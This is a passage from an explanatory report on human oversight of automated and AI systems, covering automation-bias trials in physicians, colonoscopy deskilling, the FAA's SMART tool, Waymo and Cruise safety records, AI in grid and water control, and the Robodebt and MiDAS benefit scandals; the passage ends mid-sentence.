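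Uber later turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, gradually removed the one-second delay, and let the software brake to soften a crash it couldn't prevent. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even though they are actively working on a case, unlike a safety driver waiting for something to happen. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors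 in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given advice with planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases in the group given planted errors, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

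These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians given planted errors chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the wrong advice probably had a larger effect on those who read it.

The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. It also can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians received it. The trial's advice was wrong in half of all cases. Reviewers in a real hospital would see errors less often, which might make them less watchful than the physicians in the trial.

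### Endoscopists when the AI is off

Reviewers may also lose some of their ability to work without the machine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. A common measure of an endoscopist's quality is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from roughly the three months before its introduction with those from roughly the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while the endoscopists were getting used to it.

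The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

It is hard to be sure that the AI caused the drop, because the study was observational and had no comparison centres that never introduced AI. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The endoscopists may have worked more hastily, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they acknowledge that the extra examinations could have affected the result.

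Another reason for doubt is that endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced, although a review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Something other than the AI may have lowered detection both with and without it, or the endoscopists may have become less careful even when the AI was on. Examinations with AI found adenomas more often than unaided ones in the same months, but not more often than unaided ones before the AI was introduced. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre nevertheless took the paper to indicate that AI still finds more cancers overall.

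The drop was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

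Even if the AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, a hospital might restore their performance in less time than retraining would take. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists would work both with and without AI, in random order.

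### Rules that require a human

Many governments allow algorithms on the condition that a person oversees their decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Green found that the policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but most research suggests that people can't do so reliably.

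Green also argues that a rule requiring human review can make a bad system look acceptable. Suppose an agency wants to buy a program that wrongly flags many people as fraudsters. When opponents object, the agency replies that an official will make every final decision. This satisfies the law, so the agency buys the program without fixing its errors. The official then has a long queue of cases and no information beyond the program's score. When someone is wrongly accused, the supplier and the agency can blame the official who signed. Without the rule, the agency might have had to defend the program itself.

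Green would let government agencies use algorithms, but an agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, which would have to be approved before the agency could use the algorithm. This would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones. An agency may also have no evidence about its own reviewers until they have tried the work, but it could collect some in shadow mode, where the algorithm's output doesn't affect real decisions.

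### Arranging review so that it works

A service can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding cases in which it knows the machine's output is wrong. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The 2025 trial also deliberately included AI errors to measure how much physicians relied on AI.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate with planted errors requires many test cases. If a dispatcher catches 27 of 30 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could be from about 73% to 98%. The test cases also take up time, and the service has to make sure that a planted error never sends a real ambulance to the wrong place. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A service can reduce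 the risk of reviewers losing trust in the system by telling them about the tests and revealing each planted error straight after the decision, but reviewers who expect tests may still overrule correct decisions more often.

If the dispatcher records her own assessment of the nauseous caller before seeing the software's label, the label can't influence it. A disagreement between the two then prompts her to look again. The service also learns how well she works unaided, so it would notice a decline like the one in the Polish centres.

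A reviewer who does the whole job herself saves no time by using the software. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. People may also try less hard if they know the machine's answer is coming. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which physicians became worse at finding breast cancer on scans when they expected AI support. Budzyń and colleagues also say that possible remedies, including techniques that force a person to think before accepting advice, need more study.

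Sending only doubtful cases to a person can catch more errors than having that person check every case quickly. In the time it takes to check 1,000 calls for 30 seconds each, a dispatcher could spend five minutes on each of 100 doubtful calls. Suppose she catches 30% of errors in the hurried check and 90% in the careful one. The careful review catches more errors if those 100 calls contain more than a third of the software's errors. If they contain 82%, she catches about 74% of all errors. With 10 dangerous errors per 1,000 calls, that leaves 2.6, compared with 7 after the hurried check.

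The drawback is that nobody checks the other 900 calls. The method also fails if the software can't identify doubtful calls, a weakness of most models in the Princeton tests.

A warning based on other models' ratings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint of a randomised trial, tested this with 72 physicians trained to use AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, and the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each recommendation, they also saw a score and a traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

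The trial is good evidence that a warning can help people direct their attention, but it can't show which part of the display made the difference. The method may also work less well in practice than it did in the trial, because the researchers planted the errors and the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes when errors arise naturally, and in those cases the light could be green for a wrong answer.

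Green told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that people who oversee algorithms have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). If a dispatch service spent three minutes checking each of its 1,000 daily calls, the checks would take 50 hours, or about seven full-time reviewers every day. Paying them may cancel out the savings that justified the software. Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that people whose job is mostly watching should change tasks often, which requires more staff on each shift.

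Reviewers who may have to take over also need practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. If dispatchers practised on live calls without the software, those callers would lose whatever advantage it has. Bainbridge warned that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

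## Air traffic, driverless cars, power and water

Human sign-off is the main safeguard for the newest AI tool in American air traffic management. Driverless taxis carry passengers without human sign-off, and a power grid can fail too quickly for sign-off to help.

### What SMART does

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using an AI-supported planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights around three airports near Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. On 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 US centres that direct traffic between airports. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, already sold similar software to airlines. The price usually quoted for SMART, $875 million over 12 years, also pays for a second system, which the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes as the new technological backbone of the agency's national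 command centre.

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where demand for airspace will exceed capacity, and recommends different routes or departure times. Routing flights during storms is an obvious use. According to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, the FAA now closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms often leave gaps that aircraft could safely use.

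SMART only advises the people who manage air traffic. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study its output and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual air traffic facilities. Local managers there decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

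Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that SMART also has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). If SMART crashed, radar screens would keep working.

A bad recommendation could still make controllers' work harder. Suppose a sector of airspace can take 15 aircraft at a time, and SMART misjudges a storm and plans for 20. Controllers would have to delay or divert five aircraft in bad weather. They could probably do so safely, but they would have less attention for anything else. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), and many controllers work mandatory overtime.

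### The dispute over testing

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, told NPR at the launch that it had not been involved in SMART's design, testing or implementation, so it could not say how the tool would affect controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Controllers have to handle the traffic that results from the tool's advice, which made their union an obvious group to consult about problems before launch, though its statement doesn't show that SMART is unsafe.

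In a letter on 9 October, twenty-five lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that several sources had told them frontline safety workers heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They asked whether the FAA had completed a signed safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped or shortened any reviews to meet the launch date, and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data.

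The lawmakers also asked whether the Transportation Department had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI. A White House budget office memo puts traffic control systems in that class and requires testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for operators. A planning tool that controls no traffic may fall outside the class, but the lawmakers wanted that decision in writing.

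Four days later, 23 House Democrats requested an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they questioned why the FAA had begun in some of the country's most congested airspace rather than somewhere simpler. They also feared that SMART might "hallucinate", or invent, safety-critical information. That risk applies more to language models than to forecasting software, and the FAA describes SMART's AI as predictive. But forecasts can still be badly wrong, especially in weather unlike any in the system's data.

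The FAA replied that it was still testing SMART, training staff and assessing the programme, according to Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, made the same point in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* and invited critics to come and see the software.

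These replies address the fear that a machine will direct aircraft, but they don't show that SMART's advice is good or that the people approving it would notice bad advice. Buckendorf compared the tool to an aid that lets a chess player see four or five moves ahead. If traffic managers can't see that far themselves, they face the problem Bainbridge described, in which people must check a computer that is used because they can't do the task well enough themselves. They can check that a storm is where SMART places it, but they can't easily check that rerouting 40 flights around it is the best plan.

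A local manager's approval could also make a mistake harder to correct. The lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their facility's leaders accept it, and whether anyone records the overrides. Those records would show whether local staff review the advice or just pass it on.

### The public evidence on SMART

The FAA's main published result is that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between its launch and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is about 30 hours of flying in total, and fewer than four reroutes a day. The savings are useful, but the figures don't show how many recommendations managers rejected or how many of the flights airline dispatchers would have rerouted anyway.

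The 180 reroutes are even weaker evidence about safety. Even if none had caused a problem, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 60, by the rule of three. Few such problems would endanger anyone, since controllers would normally correct them. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA therefore has to show that the tool doesn't make flying less safe, for example by measuring how often its advice overloads a sector.

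The FAA planned to validate SMART for 90 days but extended it nationwide after 50. Twenty-four House Democrats said in a letter of 24 November that they had received no substantive information showing that the FAA had validated the system before extending it. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

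FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the expansion at a House hearing on 1 December. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he said that aviation companies and other users had asked to try SMART on routes outside the Washington area, and that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project. A congressman asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, and Bedford did not name any.

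Bedford gave the example of a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, so 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes. The FAA could test this by running SMART on data from that day and many other stormy days, then comparing its advice with what planners did.

SMART's limited role makes its advice unlikely to cause an accident, but the early expansion to every centre made the tool's effects much harder to measure. While only the Washington area used it, the FAA could compare delays, diversions and controllers' workload there with those in other regions.

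### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART had affected what happened, and Air Space Intelligence also denied any link. Both had an interest in defending SMART, but later accounts support them, tracing the outage to the telecommunications network that carries radar data and radio messages.

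Officials first blamed ageing equipment, but revised their explanation as they learned more. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, to connect older parts of the network to newer digital equipment. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*, Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the main fibre-optic line had an unnoticed defect. The technician had trouble configuring the router but went ahead with what Bedford called "a bad installation", which sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line.

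Older equipment then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. The fault disrupted 17 of the 22 centres. L3Harris's statement, reported in KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*, had a different emphasis and blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. In both accounts, new equipment set off a load that caused old equipment to fail.

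Under the fallback, the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air when the stop began landed safely, using the radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked. But MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Air traffic control can respond to many failures by keeping aircraft on the ground, which is safe but expensive.

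The outage was one of several in which a backup did not work as intended. On the day SMART launched, a circuit blew at the Philadelphia facility that handles traffic at Newark, and staff found that a railway construction crew had cut the backup line. In September 2025, damage to two fibre-optic cables cut both the primary and secondary data paths for the Dallas area. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

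A hidden fault in a backup does no harm until someone needs the backup, so inspection matters as much as the equipment. Suppose a backup line breaks unnoticed about once every ten years. If technicians test it once a year, a break goes undiscovered for six months on average, and the line is dead about 5% of the time. If they test it every month, it is dead about 0.4% of the time.

These failures show that keeping the existing system also carries risks, as people who oppose waiting argue. However, SMART could not have repaired a cable or stopped a router from flooding the network. The outages are a good argument for separate cable routes, tested backups and more careful installation, since the Arkansas installation shows that modernisation can cause an outage too. They aren't evidence of how soon the FAA should rely on AI for routing advice.

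### Waymo's record on injuries

Unlike SMART, Waymo's taxis act alone. Nobody sits behind the wheel, whereas Uber's car had a safety driver in its fatal 2018 crash. The evidence on their safety is also much better, because many cars repeat the same task every day and crashes are easy to count.

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, covered driving without a human driver in four metropolitan areas up to January 2025. Compared with their estimate for human drivers in the same places, Waymo's cars had:

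| Kind of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any injury, at intersections with another vehicle | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment, at intersections with another vehicle | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The cars were also in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 they had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo's safety page reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

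Waymo has a stake in these results, but outsiders can check much of the work because the crashes come from federally required reports and Waymo publishes its data. The weakest part is the human benchmark. Kusano and colleagues took it from police records for the same kinds of roads and vehicles, and adjusted it for where in each city the taxis drive. They also allowed for crashes not reported to police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes.

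That adjustment makes Waymo's safety advantage look larger, but it accounts for only part of the difference. If human drivers had 100 injury crashes over some distance after the adjustment and Waymo had 20, Waymo's figure would be 80% lower. Without the adjustment, the human figure would be 68, and Waymo's would still be about 71% lower.

Insurance claims provide a second comparison. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a joint paper by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covers 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Waymo had two injury claims over that distance, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 expected from human drivers. If the 26 is treated as exact, two claims are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The reduction was still 90% when Waymo was compared only with newer human-driven cars, which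 have better safety equipment.

Both comparisons use average human drivers, a group that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or on their phones. That is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary trips with Waymo rides will reduce injuries, but a careful, sober driver choosing between her own car and a Waymo needs a comparison with drivers like herself. The results also come from particular cities, mostly with mild weather, and mostly from ordinary streets, because Waymo opened motorway trips to the public only in November 2025. They provide little evidence about driving in snow or about other companies' cars.

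Within those limits, the evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people is strong. A modest error in the benchmark would not reverse differences this large.

### Why deaths are still uncertain

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 25% chance of covering that distance without a death.

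Waymo cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe died after he hit the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo's fault.

The comparison with human drivers depends on whether analysts count the two deaths. If they count both, Waymo would need about 580 million miles without a third death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one, compared with 275 million miles if there had been none. Leaving both out would favour Waymo, because the human rate includes people killed through no fault of the surviving driver. Counting both would disadvantage Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many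 vehicles were involved, while this method attributes the whole death to Waymo even if three other cars were involved. A fair test would need more miles and the same counting rule for Waymo and human drivers.

The fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths too, unless the cars' remaining crashes are unusually severe. Combining injury data with the speed and type of each crash would give better evidence.

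### Recalls, investigations and shared mistakes

A low average crash rate can hide a fault that appears in every car. In December 2023, two Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software misjudged how the truck would move. Two human drivers might have made the same mistake, but a fault in shared software affects the whole fleet. Waymo updated the software and later recalled 444 cars.

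Waymo recalled 672 cars in June 2024 after one hit a utility pole, and 1,212 in May 2025 after a series of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Both recalls were software updates, so each fix could reach every affected car without a visit to a garage.

The school bus recall of December 2025 shows the limits of that advantage. In October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo cars that passed buses while children could be getting on or off. The school district in Austin recorded at least 19 violations, some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo then recalled more than 3,000 cars. In January 2026 the NTSB, which had investigated the Uber crash, began its own inquiry into the Austin cases.

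None of those violations had hurt a child, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. But they put one identifiable group at risk, which Koopman's minimum requirements would not allow even if the cars reduced injuries overall.

NHTSA opened another investigation that month after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to below 6 before the impact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Investigators also have to ask whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly near a school.

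When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The staff couldn't keep up with the number of requests, and cars stood still in the road. Waymo suspended the service. A remote team that can easily help five cars may not work as a fallback when a single failure leaves hundreds needing help at once.

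### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over, as its software required after certain crashes, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact and had not detected that the woman was under the car. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback because a stopped car can block traffic, but in this case it caused further harm. A human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car and not moved. Engineers therefore have to test a fallback as thoroughly as the driving it replaces, including when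 the software is wrong about what has just happened.

Cruise's dealings with regulators made matters worse. Its staff showed officials a video of the crash but did not point out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which also reviewed the events for Cruise. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. It recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned.

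In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's complaint about incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December. Kalra had warned that public anger after a crash could halt the whole industry, but Waymo kept expanding. California could stop one company without stopping the others because each needed its own permit and produced its own evidence.

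### Advice and control in power and water

Utilities mostly use machine learning to forecast demand, predict the output of wind and solar farms, and spot equipment that is about to fail. Staff can usually check the results before acting on them. If a model forecasts demand of 10,000 megawatts and customers use 10,500, the grid operator calls on reserve power stations, at extra cost. If a maintenance model does not detect a worn pump, the pump may fail, but a waterworks usually has a spare.

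Software with direct control can open a valve, change a chemical dose or disconnect a power line. The effects of disconnecting a line can spread through the grid because electricity immediately takes other paths.

Suppose three identical lines each carry 300 megawatts to a city, and each can safely carry 400. Software misreads a sensor and disconnects one line, so the other two now carry 450 megawatts each. Protective equipment disconnects one of them before it overheats. The last line would then have to carry 900 megawatts, so it disconnects too, and the city loses power.

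Grid operators guard against this by keeping enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line. In the example, they would limit the total to 800 megawatts, which two lines could carry, so the software's first mistake would be harmless. AI could weaken this protection by mistakenly disconnecting two lines at once, or by recommending heavier loads that save money but use up the spare capacity. The second danger exists even if the software only advises, because operators could follow its recommendations and see no problem until a line fails.

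The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) found that, on the afternoon of the 14 August 2003 blackout, alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed without warning, so operators did not realise that their lines were in trouble. Three of the utility's high-voltage lines then touched overgrown trees and went out of service within about 36 minutes, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating. The wider collapse then spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes, cutting power to about 50 million people. No AI was involved. Better monitoring software might have warned operators in time, but the blackout shows the danger of relying on software whose failure nobody notices.

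Many devices that follow the same rule can disturb a grid even if each works as intended. In July 2024, repeated faults on one transmission line in Virginia led data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards. The sudden drop raised the voltage, and operators had to bring it back down. An AI controller installed in hundreds of substations could create a similar risk if every copy responded to the same signal in the same way.

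Water systems usually give people more time. In 2021, an operator at a treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a corrosive chemical, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and changed it back. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other sensors would have raised an alarm. They blamed a hacker, though later accounts suggested that an employee may have raised the setting by mistake. The controls had accepted the higher setting, but a fixed limit on the dose would block such a command whether it came from a hacker, an employee or an AI program.

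There is no well-documented public case of an AI controller blacking out a grid or contaminating a water supply. That is weak evidence of safety, because few operators are known to let AI control critical equipment by itself, and utilities don't publish every near miss.

### The guidance on operational technology

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025, with other American agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

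In the guidance, the agencies ask operators to consider whether they need AI or whether an established method would do the job. If they use it, they should test it away from live equipment, watch for a decline in accuracy as conditions change, and keep people responsible for decisions. They should also be able to bypass the AI and keep the plant running. The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions.

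One recommendation is that the control network send the AI the readings it needs without giving it permanent access to the network. A maintenance model could then receive vibration readings from a pump but have no way to switch the pump off, even if an attacker took control of the model. SMART's separation from the controllers' systems gives similar protection.

A utility loses some of this protection when it lets AI control equipment, because the program then needs a way to send commands. The utility can still pass those commands through a monitor that enforces fixed limits. But limits on single commands won't stop a series of individually acceptable commands from slowly draining a reservoir or using up a grid's spare capacity, so the utility also needs limits on the state of the whole system.

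The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum failure rate for AI controllers. Its emphasis on human responsibility suits a waterworks where operators have hours to act. But a grid can collapse in minutes, so people have to make the important decisions beforehand, when they set the limits and the automatic protection.

### Speed, feedback and fallback

| Use of AI | Time from error to harm | How operators discover errors | What can take over |
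|---|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | Usually hours | Delays and overloaded sectors are visible, but a poor route may pass as normal | Controllers, existing planning tools, keeping flights on the ground |
| Driverless taxis | Often seconds | Crashes are visible at once, but near misses may appear only in company data | The car's own emergency response, then remote staff |
| Grid control | Less than a second to minutes | Instruments show disconnected lines, but lost spare capacity may go unnoticed | Automatic protection, then operators, who may need hours or days to restore power |
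| Water treatment | Minutes to days | Sensors detect many chemical errors quickly, but tests for bacteria can take about a day | Stored water, manual control, emergency supplies |

Human approval is most useful in flight planning and water treatment, where reviewers often have time to check, but it works only if they have independent information, such as weather radar data or a water sample. In a car or a collapsing grid, the first response has to be automatic, and engineers must test it before anyone depends on it.

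Driverless taxis have the best safety evidence because minor crashes are common enough to count and affect only a few people each. Grid operators can't learn from blackouts this way, since large ones are rare and each can harm millions. They have to rely more on simulation and on equipment that keeps working safely when the AI is wrong. The FAA can check SMART more easily than grid operators can check their AI, because SMART makes recommendations every day and staff can compare each one with the traffic that followed.

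A city can suspend its driverless taxis at short notice, and most passengers will find another way to travel. The FAA can stop using SMART and return to its earlier planning methods, as long as staff stay in practice with them. But a water utility can't stop supplying water while engineers look for a fault. It should therefore let AI control a pump only if staff can still run it manually, even when the AI makes fewer mistakes than they do.

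## Welfare, health care and emergency calls

Wrong benefit decisions are harder to notice than a power cut because each person is told separately, usually by letter. Thousands of people can receive the same wrong decision before anyone notices the pattern. Hospitals and emergency call desks learn of errors sooner, but often only after a patient has been harmed.

### How one mistake reaches thousands of people

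Suppose a benefit agency pays 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are cheating. Its software flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest claimants. The software therefore flags 1,800 cheats and 4,900 honest people, so 73% of the people it flags are innocent.

If an official checked each case before acting, most of the 4,900 would never know they had been flagged. The harm starts when the agency treats the flag as proof and sends a demand for money. The claimant then has to show that the demand is wrong, perhaps with payslips from an employer that closed years ago. Her appeal may take months, during which the agency may stop her payments or take money from her wages.

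The agency's records can understate its error rate. If only one in ten of the innocent people appeals and wins, the agency reverses 490 of its 6,700 decisions, so its error rate appears to be 7% instead of 73%.

### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government launched a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

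For example, a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six months. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while claiming. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The method is accurate only for people who earn the same amount all year, who are the least likely to need a benefit for part of it.

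The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a policy paper that called for a royal commission. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

Many people could not disprove their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but the markers identifying them on file often lapsed. Private collectors pursued some of the debts.

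A tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, but each ruling applied only to one person's debt. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government relied on averaging alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, most of which was refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

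Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted. Anyone with a few payslips could have found the fault. The scheme lasted over four years because officials did not act on what claimants, tribunals and critics told them.

### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. Lawsuits allege that when an employer said a worker had quit and the worker said she had lost her job, the software defaulted to the employer's account and charged the worker with fraud. According to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus fines of 400% and interest. A worker who had received $3,000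 would owe $15,000 before interest.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that MiDAS also searched old claims, some from as early as 2007. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The agency seized pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the State of Michigan (2022). Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, which gave it little financial reason to question the results.

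Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different cases. The most complete figures are in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, which describes a review of findings from October 2013 to September 2015:

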